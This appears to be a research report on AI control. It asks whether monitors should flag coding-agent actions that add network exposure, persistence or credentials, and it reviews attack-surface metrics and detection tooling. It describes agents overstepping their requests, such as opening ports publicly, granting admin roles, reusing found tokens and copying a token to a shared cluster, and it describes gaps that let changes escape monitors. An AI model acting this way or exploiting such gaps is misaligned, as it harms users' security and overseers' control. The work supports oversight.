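# Flagging AI agent actions that expand the attack surface

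## AI control, trusted monitors and the proposal to flag new exposure

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act on a computer. Given a task, a coding agent reads files, runs commands, installs software and calls cloud services until it finishes or gets stuck. Some of those steps make the computer easier to attack. The agent may open a port (a numbered entry point through which programs on other machines can connect), leave behind a way to log in later, or create a password or access token. Each of these steps enlarges the attack surface, which is the security term for the parts of a system that an attacker could use to get in, get data out or do damage.

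One proposal for supervising agents is to have a monitor flag every action that expands the attack surface, whatever the agent intended. This is appealing because a monitor can check whether a port has been opened without inferring the agent's motives. But ordinary engineering work often involves opening ports and creating keys and tokens, so the monitor would flag a lot of routine work that someone would then have to review.

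### Agent actions and the three kinds of new exposure

An agent action is one step that an agent takes through a tool, such as a shell command or a call to a cloud service. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists the ways such a step can affect something worth protecting: accessing files, executing commands, communicating over a network, or updating persistent state. A command that changes a firewall is an action in this sense, but a message describing the change to the user is not.

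Most agent actions are of no use to an attacker. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode in which a second model checks actions before they run. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Permission modes*, the check skips most file reads and most edits inside the project folder but covers nearly everything else, especially shell commands and network requests.

An action is surface-expanding if it adds network exposure, persistence or credentials. Network exposure means that more parties can reach a service or machine than before. Persistence is anything left on a system that lets access or code execution continue after the session ends, such as a scheduled job that restarts a program every night. A credential is a password, key, token or role that grants access. The categories overlap. A login key left on a server is both a credential and a form of persistence, and a monitor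 can flag it under either label.

An agent expands the attack surface when it adds a credential, but not merely by reading an existing one. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), which deals with a common standard for connecting models to outside tools, notes that engineering agents come across secrets everywhere, including database passwords, cloud access keys and service account tokens. What an agent does with a key it finds may still be worse than anything on the list above.

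### The test dashboard

Suppose a developer asks an agent to let a colleague see a test dashboard, a web page showing results from an unfinished product. The dashboard runs on a cloud machine that accepts connections only from the developer's laptop. The agent changes the firewall to open the dashboard's port to the whole internet. It adds an SSH key to the machine's accepted keys so that it can log in remotely again if the dashboard crashes. Then it creates an access token for the colleague that never expires, so that the link keeps working.

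Each step helps with the task but could also help a later attacker. People constantly scan the public internet for open ports, so strangers may well find the dashboard. Anyone who steals the private half of the SSH key can log in to the machine itself, which is much more serious than viewing a web page. The token will still work next year for anyone who finds it in an old chat message. The agent could have limited the exposure by admitting only the colleague's address, doing without the key, and setting the token to expire on Friday.

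The example is invented, but real agents make similar choices. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal session in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account, and the automatic check stopped it.

### What AI control assumes about the agent

AI control refers to safety measures meant to work even if the AI system in use is not trustworthy. *AI Control*, by Redwood Research, the group that introduced the approach, defines an AI as controlled if it cannot cause damage even when it is badly misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers never intended. Control therefore depends on how much harm the system could do if it tried.

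Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends treating the model much like an untrusted insider, with the access control, anomaly detection, logging and auditing that companies already use for such people. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also treats the model as untrusted. A well-behaved model may reduce how much the defences must stop, but security must not depend on its good behaviour alone. Policy documents have taken up the idea too. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) gives control its own chapter, and the companion report on agents lists "least privilege" first among its principles. Least privilege is the old security rule that a program should have only the access its task requires, and the dashboard agent broke that rule three times.

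This distrust is a working assumption and doesn't imply that any particular agent is untrustworthy. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. It may be overeager, understanding the goal but going further than the user would approve. It may make an honest mistake about what a command will affect. It may have read a web page or file in which an outsider planted instructions (prompt injection). Or it may be misaligned, though Anthropic, writing when auto mode was new, did not see this in practice. Overeagerness fits the dashboard case best, but a planted instruction could have produced the same three commands and the same open port.

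A trusted monitor is a model that checks the agent's actions and that operators trust not to work against them. It is usually weaker than the agent because more capable models are harder to verify as trustworthy. The monitor reads a record of what the agent did and returns a verdict, or a score for how suspicious the record looks.

Companies do not always use a weaker model as the monitor. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reported that OpenAI built the monitor for its own coding agents on GPT-5.4 Thinking, which was not a small model at the time. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which describes a typical frontier AI company based on model cards, risk reports and staff presentations, also assumes monitors with the abilities of a frontier model. Claude Code is closer to the standard arrangement, because its check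 runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, while the agent may be one of Anthropic's larger models.

### The review budget

People could check agent actions themselves, and Claude Code long relied on this by default, asking the user to approve a command before running it. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 users were approving 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show how well users catch dangerous ones. To test this, the company hired 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

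Two things weaken this evidence somewhat: Anthropic makes the product that did well in the comparison, and the testers worked in a mock environment with nothing of their own at stake. An engineer reviewing a command aimed at their own production database would presumably do better than 13.6%. The decline over a session is harder to discount, and it bears directly on any scheme that sends people more things to approve. The same article reports that when Claude submitted a whole plan for approval, users rejected it 39% of the time. People do seem to push back when the question is substantial and infrequent.

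Large deployments therefore ration human review. The review budget, which is the number of flagged actions that people can examine in a given time, is tiny compared with the number of actions agents produce. At OpenAI, by Tarre's account, tens of millions of recorded agent sessions led to about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts that went to people, or fewer than one per ten thousand sessions. The generic company in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* uses automated monitors, then filtering and summarising, then what the paper calls "bounded human audit". Google DeepMind's paper describes a similar arrangement, in which a system that is cheap to run checks everything and passes the most suspicious or unclear cases to more capable monitors that cost more to run.

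A person may never see a record flagged at the lowest level of monitoring. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that later filters can discard it. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag staged attacks, but GovAI objects that the company does not publish how many of those flags reach human reviewers.

### A strong and a weak version

Flagging an action means marking it for closer review by a better model or a person. The agent may or may not have to wait for the review.

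In the strong version of the proposal, the monitor flags for review every action that expands the attack surface by adding network exposure, persistence or a credential, regardless of the agent's purpose. The strictest form flags even actions that the user or operator has specifically authorised, although the authorisation may settle the review in seconds.

In the weak version, the monitor weighs new exposure alongside what the user asked for, how sensitive the machine is, how wide the opening is and what else the agent did in the session. It flags the action if the evidence as a whole looks suspicious enough. The versions differ in how much weight new exposure gets. A small weight changes the decision only in doubtful cases, but if the weight is large enough for new exposure alone to cross the threshold, the weak version becomes the strong one.

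In the dashboard example, the strong version flags three actions. The weak version would probably flag two, the open port and the SSH key. The port is out of proportion to the request because it admits everyone, when the developer wanted to give access to one colleague. Nothing in the request supports the SSH key, since nobody mentioned coming back later. The token might pass because sharing a private page usually takes some credential, though its missing expiry date counts against it. If the developer had asked the agent to open the port to the internet for that afternoon's demo, the strong version would still flag it. The reviewer would then use one unit of the review budget on a benign trigger, an alert that correctly reports an event with a legitimate reason behind it. A weak-version monitor could let the action through.

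Claude Code already has rules aimed at these effects. By default the check blocks an agent from installing persistence such as SSH keys or scheduled jobs, opening a tunnel that makes a local service reachable from the public internet, granting permissions in a cloud account, and requesting the machine's own credentials. This still falls short of the strong version, because a user can clear most blocks by naming the action together with the detail that makes it dangerous. According to Anthropic's documentation, the only default rule that no request can override is the one against sending private data out. The design therefore relies heavily on authorisation. The two versions differ over whether it should, and over whether a monitor can judge authorisation reliably when an agent can easily claim any purpose.

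### Effects, wording and reasoning

Neither version depends on language that sounds malicious. A filter on wording searches messages and code for signs of an attack, such as a known exploit or talk of a backdoor. A chain-of-thought monitor reads the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and OpenAI's monitor also reads the tool use. Both the filter and the monitor would probably find nothing in the dashboard session, because reasoning such as "The colleague needs to see the page, so I will open the port" is honest and polite.

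Anthropic likewise observes that overeager agents in general are hard to catch because there is no hostile reasoning to find. *Agents can do destructive actions unprompted*, from Zenity Labs, a security vendor's research group, describes agents that do damage while trying to complete a task they may not have fully understood. Its requirements for a monitor include detecting a destructive action even when the agent never mentions it.

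Anthropic also removed the agent's own messages from what the checking model sees, so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. The model sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. When the company added the agent's messages and the tools' output, the check did worse on a test set of overeager actions. The company also tried showing the model tool calls alone, which let the fewest dangerous actions through but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. The strong version of the proposal is much like a monitor that cannot see the user's request, so there is little reason to expect a different pattern of errors from it.

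Monitoring effects can also miss bad aims. A model whose actions look ordinary may reveal such an aim only in its reasoning, so Anthropic regards the two kinds of monitoring as complementary. Many harmful actions also create no new exposure. The same article gives five examples adapted from the company's incident log: an agent that deleted remote code branches after a vague request to clean up, one that tried to cancel a job that may have been someone else's, one that set out to post a script on a public sharing site, one that skipped a failed safety check, and one that hit a login error and searched configuration files for other tokens. None of the five clearly opens a port, leaves a way back in or creates a credential, and only the search for tokens comes close, so a monitor that flagged only new exposure could have missed them all. Anthropic picked these cases to illustrate a product,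 so they don't show how often each kind of harm occurs.

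## What an attack surface is and how a change in it is measured

Researchers have tried to measure attack surfaces since 2003, and a monitor could use their methods, with some care, to detect when an agent has enlarged one. In the dashboard example, the agent added its own key to a machine that already accepted SSH logins. The best-known metric implies that the machine's attack surface stayed roughly the same size, even though the key was probably the most dangerous thing the agent left behind.

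### Howard's list

Michael Howard of Microsoft introduced the idea as a way to compare versions of Windows. Howard, Pincus and Wing developed it further in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*. They listed 20 features of Windows that attackers had often used, gave each a weight, and added up the weights of every instance on a running machine. They chose this over counting known bugs partly because such a count leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet.

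Each kind of action that expands the attack surface matches an item on the list. An open socket (roughly, a port on which some program is listening) adds 1.0 to the score. A background service adds 0.4, plus 0.8 if it runs by default and 0.9 if it runs as administrator. A user account adds 0.7, or 1.6 if it belongs to the administrators' group. An agent that installed a service that runs by default as administrator would therefore raise the score by 2.1, about twice as much as opening a socket would.

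Howard and his co-authors also scored systems before and after applying Microsoft's security checklists for web servers, which involve disabling services and removing unneeded accounts. The score fell from 598.3 to 395.4 for Windows NT 4.0 and from 342.2 to 305.1 for Windows 2000. The Code Red worm did not affect machines locked down in this way, so the score moved in the right direction. This is mild support for the score at best, because the checklists and the score cover much the same features.

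Howard and colleagues warned against reading much into the total, because a machine with many sockets and no accounts can get the same score as one with many accounts and no sockets. They preferred to compare the counts class by class. They also imagined a "dial" on a developer's screen that would show whether the latest change had increased or decreased the attack surface. The proposed monitor is quite close to that dial, except that an agent makes the changes instead of a developer.

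### Methods, channels and data

Howard's list depended on knowing Windows very well. Manadhata and Wing tried the same approach on four versions of Linux, as they describe in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (2011). They drew up 14 classes of features from public vulnerability bulletins but found no systematic way to choose weights, so they just counted instances. They then looked for a method based on how a program exchanges data with the outside world, one that wouldn't require a history of past attacks.

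Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, set out that method. They measure a system along three dimensions:

- Methods are the functions in the program's code. A method is an entry point if it receives data from outside, as when a web server reads a request, and an exit point if it sends data out, as when it writes to a log file. It can also do either indirectly. A function that checks passwords is an indirect entry point if another function receives the login and passes it on.
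- Channels are the means of connecting to the system, such as network sockets.
- Data items are files, cookies, database records and other lasting data that the program shares with its surroundings. An attacker who can edit a configuration file can send data into a server without ever connecting to it.

Each of these resources adds to the attack surface according to the ratio of its damage potential to the effort an attacker needs to use it. A method's damage potential depends on the privilege with which it runs, because an attacker who takes over the method gains that privilege. A channel's damage potential depends on its protocol, and a data item's depends on its type. For example, a file can contain executable code, but a Windows registry entry can't. For all three kinds of resource, the effort depends on access rights. An attacker has to do more work to call a function that requires a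 login than one that doesn't.

If der stands for this ratio, the measurement of a system is three sums:

$$AS = \Big\langle \sum_{m \in M} \mathrm{der}(m),\ \sum_{c \in C} \mathrm{der}(c),\ \sum_{d \in I} \mathrm{der}(d) \Big\rangle$$

The first sum covers every entry or exit point (M), the second covers the channels (C), and the third covers any data items that an attacker might influence or read (I). Keeping the sums separate avoids some of the problems with Howard's total.

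### Two mail servers and two FTP servers

Manadhata and colleagues tried the method on two IMAP servers, which let people read their email, and two FTP servers, which transfer files. They searched the C code for functions that call standard routines for reading or writing data. Then they ran each server in its default set-up and recorded which sockets it opened and which files it used. They gave root privilege, which is full control of the machine, a value of 5 and an ordinary logged-in user's privilege a value of 3. For effort, they gave access without a login a value of 1 and access with a login a value of 3.

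| Server | Methods | Channels | Data items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier (IMAP) | 522.00 | 2.25 | 72.13 |
| Cyrus (IMAP) | 383.60 | 3.25 | 66.50 |
| ProFTPD (FTP) | 312.99 | 1.00 | 18.90 |
| Wu-FTPD (FTP) | 392.33 | 1.00 | 17.60 |

Higher numbers mean more exposure. The authors concluded that Cyrus was more secure than Courier on methods and data but less secure on channels, and that an administrator should choose between them according to which of these presents more risk. ProFTPD had less exposure than Wu-FTPD on methods, the same on channels and slightly more on data. Two of the method totals don't match the authors' tables, which give 473.67 for Courier and 322.00 for ProFTPD, but correcting them doesn't change the rankings.

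The small numbers in the channels column are the most useful for a monitor. Cyrus scores 1.00 higher than Courier because it opens one extra port, which people use to edit their mail filters. A socket that only logged-in users on the same machine can reach adds 0.25. The metric thus gives an opening to the network four times the weight of a local one, which seems sensible, although the exact ratio is arbitrary.

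The evidence for the method is decent but indirect. The researchers surveyed 20 experienced Linux administrators, of whom 95% agreed that methods and channels were the right things to measure and 70% agreed that the ratio indicates how likely attackers are to use a resource. They also drew 202 observations from Microsoft's security bulletins and found that severity ratings tended to be higher for flaws in more privileged code and lower for flaws that needed more access to exploit. They did not check the server scores against real attacks. Manadhata and Wing later reported that most of the security patches they examined in open-source programs, such as Firefox and ProFTPD, reduced the measured attack surface.

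The Sasser worm exploited a flaw in a Windows interface that everyone could access in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. It did not affect Windows Server 2003, where Microsoft had restricted the interface to local administrators.

### Before and after an agent's action

For an agent, the natural measure of change is the measurement after an action minus the measurement before it, taken separately for each dimension:

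$$\Delta AS = AS_{\text{after}} - AS_{\text{before}}$$

This version of the dashboard example uses illustrative values. The dashboard program runs with privilege 5 and has two functions that handle outside data. The first receives each request and checks the visitor's token. Anyone who can connect can call it (access value 1), so it contributes 5/1 = 5. The second shows the test results once the token has passed the check. It requires a login (access value 3), so it contributes 5/3, or about 1.7.

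While the firewall admitted only the developer's laptop, a stranger on the internet could reach neither function. For that stranger, opening the port raises the methods sum from 0 to about 6.7 and the channels sum from 0 to 1, while the data sum does not change.

The result depends on measuring from the stranger's position. Manadhata and Tan's team recorded the sockets that a server opened, but their calculation ignores any firewall in front of it. By that method the dashboard's port was already open, so the agent's change comes to zero. Howard's count also gives zero, because a program was already listening. A monitor therefore also has to check who can reach the port. Howard and colleagues partly addressed this by suggesting separate scores for the local and the remote attack surface. A cloud machine probably needs more than two, since the people who can reach it might be one colleague,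 everyone on the company network or everyone on the internet. If the agent had admitted only the colleague's address, the change would have been zero for a stranger and the full 6.7 for someone who had broken into the colleague's laptop.

The metric captures the SSH key and the token even less well, because neither adds a method or a channel. The SSH server was already running, its functions were already behind a login, and it already read its list of accepted keys from a file. If the agent had to create that file, the data sum would rise slightly. So even after the correction for reachability, the metric registers one of the agent's three steps and more or less misses the two that create credentials.

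Subtracting one total from the other can also hide a new opening. Manadhata discusses this in a chapter of *Moving Target Defense II* (Jajodia, Ghosh and colleagues, 2013), a book about defenders who keep altering their systems so that old attacks stop working. A defender can switch some features on and others off so that the total stays the same, even though the new features may allow new attacks. An agent that closes one port and opens another would have the same effect.

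Manadhata's own measure of a "shift" doesn't solve the problem, because it counts the resources that a defender has removed or made less useful to an attacker. Pure additions score nothing, on the grounds that every old attack still works. For a monitor the formula needs to run the other way:

$$\text{Additions} = |R_{\text{after}} \setminus R_{\text{before}}| + |\{r \text{ in both} : \mathrm{der}_{\text{after}}(r) > \mathrm{der}_{\text{before}}(r)\}|$$

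R is the set of all resources on the attack surface, so this counts new resources and old ones that now contribute more to it. An agent can't lower the count by closing other resources.

### How much depends on the weights

Manadhata and Wing say that the choice of numbers is subjective and that they can't automate it. Different choices can also reverse the ranking of two systems. When Manadhata and Tan's team varied the gaps between privilege levels and between access levels, the FTP server ProFTPD went from scoring lower than Wu-FTPD (349.7 against 444.6) to scoring higher (1785.3 against 1672.1).

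Comparing a machine with its own earlier state is safer. *A Formal Model for A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing, 2007), an earlier paper with almost the same title, proved that if a system gains resources and everything else stays equal, the set of potential attacks on it grows. The measurement rises whatever the weights are, and they affect only the size of the rise. This favours the strong version of the proposal, at least on ease of measurement, because the monitor only has to establish that the agent added something. The weak version needs weights or some other form of judgement.

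A larger attack surface doesn't prove that it contains a vulnerability. The 2007 paper's full risk estimate multiplies each resource's ratio by the probability that the resource has an exploitable flaw. Those probabilities are very hard to estimate, so the paper sets them all to 1. That is a cautious assumption for a company choosing a mail server. For a monitor, it means that a flag marks an opportunity, and the reviewer still has to work out whether anyone could exploit it. If the dashboard's token check is sound, a stranger who finds the open port sees only a refusal.

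The condition "everything else equal" also matters. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) advises caution with the metric because uninstalling security software can shrink the attack surface without making the machine safer. An agent can also enlarge the attack surface without making the machine less safe, by installing a security tool that runs as a service and listens on a port.

A sum can also understate the danger of one item that is far worse than the rest. Manadhata and colleagues compare a system that has 1,000 entry points, each with a ratio of 1, with a system that has a single entry point with a ratio of 999. The first gets the larger measurement, although it is intuitively safer. They don't expect such cases among similar systems, and a machine just before one command is very similar to the same machine just after it. But a single command can create a cloud role with full administrative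 control, which is much like the entry point with a ratio of 999. A monitor should probably report the largest single addition as well as the total.

### Stolen credentials and brief openings

The metric handles credentials badly because it assumes a login is always equally hard to get past. In the example, the function behind the login contributes 1.7 whether one person has a token or fifty people do, and whether the tokens are in a password manager or an old chat message. A login doesn't stop a thief who has a working token, so for that thief the same function is effectively worth 5.

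Other metrics exclude this problem by design. *Quantifying the Attack Surface of a Web Application*, by Heumann, Keller and Türpe, presents a score with 22 components that people can estimate without the source code, which would suit a monitor. However, the score excludes insider threats and attacks on users, such as phishing for passwords. This limit is reasonable for testing a web application, but it doesn't work for a monitor that is supposed to flag new credentials, because the main danger of a new credential is that someone else may get hold of it.

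Howard's score and Manadhata and Wing's metric each describe a system at one moment and have no term for time. If an agent opens a port for ten minutes and closes it before the second measurement, the measured change is zero, even if a stranger connected while it was open. A token that expires on Friday also counts the same as one that never expires. *A Survey on Security Metrics* mentions a variant that counts only the part of the attack surface that has already been used. This helps in analysing past incidents, but it leaves out unused openings that may be used later. Comparing the system's state after every action, rather than only at the end of the session, would catch most short-lived openings like the port. Recording when each opening is due to close would distinguish the token that expires from the one that doesn't.

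### Which definition suits a monitor

Someone who asks for a flag on "attack surface" may not have any of these metrics in mind. *Attack Surface Definitions* (Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 644 works found by searching for the phrase, and 71% of them used it without defining it or citing a definition. The paper also found 48 different definitions, and sorted the ones that other papers had cited into six themes: methods, adversaries, flows, features, barriers and reachable vulnerabilities.

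The choice among these definitions would change what a monitor flags. If the attack surface consists of reachable vulnerabilities, a system without vulnerabilities has no attack surface, and opening a port on it is not an expansion. *ICAR, a categorical framework to connect vulnerability, threat and asset managements* (2023) uses a simple indicator of this sort, the sum of the severity scores of known vulnerabilities. Creating an SSH key would leave that sum unchanged. If the attack surface consists of barriers such as firewalls and security policies, the dashboard agent's firewall change counts, but its new token may not. The adversaries definition covers the ways an attacker could cause damage, so the monitor would have to judge which attacks are feasible. Definitions based on methods or flows require tracing data through a program, which is difficult for a monitor that has only a list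 of shell commands.

Recent papers on AI agents define the term in other ways. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) defines an agent's attack surface at each step as the number of risky tools visible to it. *SoK* (2026), an overview of attacks on AI agents, proposes measuring the shortest path from an untrusted input to a privileged action. Both measure how exposed or powerful the agent is, whereas the flag concerns what the agent leaves open on other systems. An agent whose only tool is a shell would score 1 on the tool count but could still open every port on the machine. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* also counts exposure without authorisation separately, which seems worth copying. A monitor could then report an opening and the permission for it as two facts, and let the operator decide whether permission cancels the flag.

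Theisen and colleagues consider the definition by Howard, Pincus and Wing the standard one, but they advise choosing whichever theme fits one's field. The theme that fits a monitor is features, which means listing the specific things an attacker could use, such as open ports and services that run by default. This requires no source code, vulnerability database or theory about the attacker, and it is very close to Howard's original list.

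A monitor would list network exposure, persistence and credentials, and for each entry it would need to record who can use it, what privilege it gives and when it expires. An action expands the attack surface if it adds an entry or widens an existing one. By this definition, all three of the dashboard agent's steps expand it, because the firewall change widens an entry and the SSH key and the token each add one.

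The drawback is that someone has to draw up the list, and it will have gaps. This led Manadhata and Wing to look for a different method. Howard, Pincus and Wing named several gaps in their own list, including programs that Windows might run automatically when it encounters a certain type of file.

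## Detecting new network access, persistence and credentials

A detector for new network access, persistence and credentials records the agent's action, works out what the action does, compares the system before and after, and emits an event describing the change. Recording is fairly easy. The hard parts are working out the effect and confirming it, because an agent can open the same port in many ways and some attempts fail.

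### From a command to an event

The software that runs an agent can log every tool call with the time and the account used. This log shows what the agent attempted, which may differ from what happened. In *Sandman*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a service that Amazon built to run coding agents in sandboxes, isolated environments that limit the damage an agent can do elsewhere. An earlier version of the service could report a failed command as successful if the command's status arrived in pieces. Their records don't show how often this happened.

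The detector has to judge a command by what it does, however it is written. Anthropic gives this instruction to the model that checks actions in Claude Code's auto mode. If the agent writes a script to a file and then runs it, the model judges the script's contents, and it treats several commands joined together as one action.

The dashboard agent could have opened its port with a shell command, a call to the cloud provider, a Python script, or an edit to a configuration file that a deployment system applies an hour later. The configuration edit is harder to detect because the port doesn't open while the agent is working. According to Anthropic, Claude Code blocks a commit or push that would widen what a deployment publishes, whether or not the push starts the deployment.

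Claude Code's check runs before the action and doesn't see the output of most earlier commands, so it has to predict what the action will do. For a few destructive commands, Claude Code improves the prediction by first running `git status` itself and showing the model whether there is uncommitted work to lose. Looking up the current firewall rules before an agent changes them would help in the same way.

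Only a comparison of the system before and after an action can show whether a predicted change took effect. Sandman gives some idea of how long this takes. Before reusing a container to grade an agent's work, it compares the container with a recorded baseline that covers the code repository, installed packages, system and home directories, environment variables, time zone and running processes. The median check took between 0.23 and 0.51 seconds across the studies that Yan and colleagues recorded. Differences led Sandman to use a fresh container in 8 of 64,199 checks on the SWE-bench Verified coding tasks. On SWE-Gym, another set of coding tasks, it did so in 23.7% of checks, often because the tests had rebuilt some files.

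These numbers don't count harmful changes, but they suggest that the comparison is practical to run after most actions and that comparing everything would turn up a lot of ordinary build output. A detector should probably compare only listening ports, firewall rules, accounts, keys, roles and anything that starts programs automatically. It would miss changes to anything else.

For the dashboard session, the detector would emit three events. The values here are illustrative:

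| | Firewall change | SSH key | Access token |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent opened | The dashboard's port | Remote login to the machine | The dashboard's pages |
| To whom | Anyone on the internet | Anyone with the private half of the key | Anyone with the token |
| With what privilege | Sending requests to the dashboard program | Everything the login account can do | Viewing test results |
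| For how long | Until someone changes the firewall | Until someone removes the key | No expiry date |
| On whose account | The developer's cloud account | The machine's login account | The developer's dashboard account |

The last row is hard to fill in because agents usually act under an identity that belongs to a person or a service. Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, points out that an attacker's commands inside a hijacked program may look like the work of a legitimate service account. One remedy is to attach the agent's identity at the network level. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes sandboxes whose permitted connections carry the sandbox's identity to a shared gateway, so the gateway logs which sandbox made each request.

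### Network exposure

On the machine, the useful evidence is which ports are listening, which addresses each port accepts connections from, and which program is listening on it. Firewall changes appear in the machine's settings or in the cloud provider's audit log.

The detector also needs a record of outgoing connections, because a tunnel can make a local service public without a firewall change. The agent connects out to a relay, and strangers can then reach the service through that connection. Elastic's current rules include one for possible tunnelling through Tailscale, a tool that links machines into a private network.

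MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, groups techniques under tactics, meaning what the attacker hopes to achieve. It has no tactic specifically for opening a port. Tunnels fit best under Command and Control, which covers how attackers communicate with machines they have broken into. Firewall changes fit under attacks on a system's defences. MITRE reorganised that part of the catalogue in April 2026, splitting the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to its *Updates* (2026). *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the security vendor Cymulate, lists changes to the Windows host firewall among the new techniques.

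Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* explains how customers can move their own rules to version 19, since the editor no longer accepts the old categories. MITRE then released version 20 in October, with more techniques that involve AI. An event should therefore describe the opening in plain words and include the ATT&CK category only as a label that may change.

New network access is often harmless. Developers regularly run test servers, containers publish ports so that other containers can reach them, and installing a database usually starts a service that listens for connections. Many of these accept connections only from the same machine, so the event needs the "to whom" field.

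Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer, has no built-in login. According to detection.fyi, a site that republishes detection rules, one of Elastic's rules fires when an Ollama server accepts a connection from an external address. Such a connection proves that outsiders can reach the server, and the rule ignores the many copies that only their owners use. However, the alert comes only after someone has connected.

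A detector that reads only firewall rules can also misjudge when an exposure ends, because a connection may outlast the rule that allowed it. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training agents, describes a proxy that tightens a sandbox's network policy. Before it confirms the switch, it closes every connection that the sandbox opened under the old policy. If the dashboard agent restored the original firewall rule without closing existing connections, a stranger who had already connected might stay connected, and the detector would report that the exposure was over.

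### Persistence

Persistence is an ATT&CK tactic, and the evidence for it is mostly in files. A detector should monitor accepted SSH keys, scheduled jobs, background service definitions, and login scripts. It should also check for processes still running after the session ends.

An AI agent's configuration file is another place to watch, because it may list outside servers that supply the agent with tools through the Model Context Protocol. Elastic's rule *Unusual Process Modifying GenAI Configuration File* fires when an unusual program edits such a file. Elastic warns that an unauthorised server on that list can run commands the next time someone starts the AI tool. Elastic wrote the rule in December 2025 and last updated it in October 2026. It carries the Persistence tag and a "medium" noise label.

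Agents often set up persistence as a legitimate part of a task. A user may ask for a nightly backup or a test server that restarts after a crash, and many software packages install a background service without prompting the user.

The infrastructure around an agent can also leave containers and sandboxes behind. In a stress test of Sandman, the cluster sometimes created containers even though callers had cancelled the requests for them, and 5,904 of these remained until an automatic clean-up at the end. In another test, a rival system, OpenSandbox, left sandboxes running after 191 of 215 cancelled requests. A forgotten sandbox can still execute code, so it counts as persistence by the report's definition, but the agent didn't decide to leave it running. The event should record whether the agent or the infrastructure was responsible, because fixing a sandbox service that fails to clean up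 has little to do with the agent.

When a scheduled job runs, the operating system's scheduler starts it, so the new process has no visible connection to the agent. The detector has to catch the agent creating the job or compare the list of scheduled jobs before and after the session.

### Credentials and roles

Most new keys, tokens and roles appear in the audit logs of the cloud provider and of Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines. On a single machine, the detector can check the lists of accounts and accepted keys for changes.

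Elastic also has rules that monitor credential use after creation. One fires when a long-lived AWS key is used from a new internet address, and another when a single token is used from several addresses. These rules help because examining a new token can't show whether someone will steal it later.

ATT&CK puts creating an account or adding a login key mainly under Persistence. Its Credential Access category covers ways of obtaining credentials, such as stealing a password file. Elastic's *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* is labeled Credential Access and has a risk score of 73, whereas the rule on configuration files scores 47. Someone who picked rules by their "credential" label would get many alerts about agents reading secrets, which doesn't expand the attack surface, and could miss a new SSH key.

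Agents also have legitimate reasons to grant permissions. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the sandbox platform that DeepSeek uses for training, where authorised agents can create sub-projects and grant management permissions within them. They use the same system as human staff, and nobody can grant a permission they lack. This rule limits the power of a new grant, but each grant still adds someone who could misuse it or lose a password.

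Copying an existing credential is harder to detect than creating one. Anthropic mentions an internal incident in which an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to a shared computing cluster. More people could then use the token, but an audit log of new tokens would not record this because none was created. Under the definition from the previous section, this widens an existing entry. To catch it, a detector has to recognise secrets in the agent's commands and in the files the agent writes.

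### Comparing an old access policy with a new one

In AWS, Amazon's cloud service, a policy lists which actions an identity may take on which resources. Agents often edit policies, and it can be hard to tell from the text whether an edit adds access. If an agent replaces ten named permissions with one wildcard, the policy gets shorter but may allow far more. Deleting a line also adds access if the line prohibited something, while a complete rewrite may leave access unchanged.

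AWS offers a tool for this problem, as part of a service called IAM Access Analyzer. AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess* takes an existing policy and a new one as inputs and checks whether the new one allows any access that the old one didn't. If $A(P)$ is the set of all requests that policy $P$ allows, the policy adds access when

$$A(P_{\text{new}}) \setminus A(P_{\text{old}}) \neq \varnothing$$

Like the count of additions in the previous section, this check ignores access the agent gives up. According to AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*, the service uses automated reasoning, meaning it analyses the logic of the policies instead of testing sample requests. In an AWS demonstration, someone adds file storage access to a policy that previously covered a different service, and the check reports new access. The person then decides whether they intended the change.

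The "existing policy" can be a reference policy instead of the one in force. AWS publishes reference policies that an operator can adapt to set a ceiling on access. Comparing a new policy with the previous one flags every increase, as the strong version of the proposal requires, while comparing it with a ceiling flags only access beyond what the operator has already accepted, which is closer to the weak version. Using a ceiling would produce fewer alerts, but an agent could add access up to that ceiling without triggering one.

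AWS has two related checks. One tests whether a policy grants permissions that the operator names, and the other tests whether it makes a resource public. The second is closest to flagging the dashboard's open port, because both concern who can get in.

These checks analyse only the policies they are given. AWS's *Checks for validating policies* explains that they can't determine whether an account belongs to a particular organisation, so they can't compare access that depends on membership. In the earlier billing case, Claude chose a role with full administrative control. If that role already existed, its policy didn't change, so comparing its old and new versions would reveal nothing. The detector would have to compare the combined policies that applied to the user before and after the action. This comparison would still miss a second key for the same account, because adding a key doesn't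 change any policy.

### Fixed policy and anomaly detection

Intrusion detection has two broad approaches. With a fixed policy, someone writes down what is allowed or forbidden, and the system reports violations. With anomaly detection, the system learns what is usual and reports departures from it.

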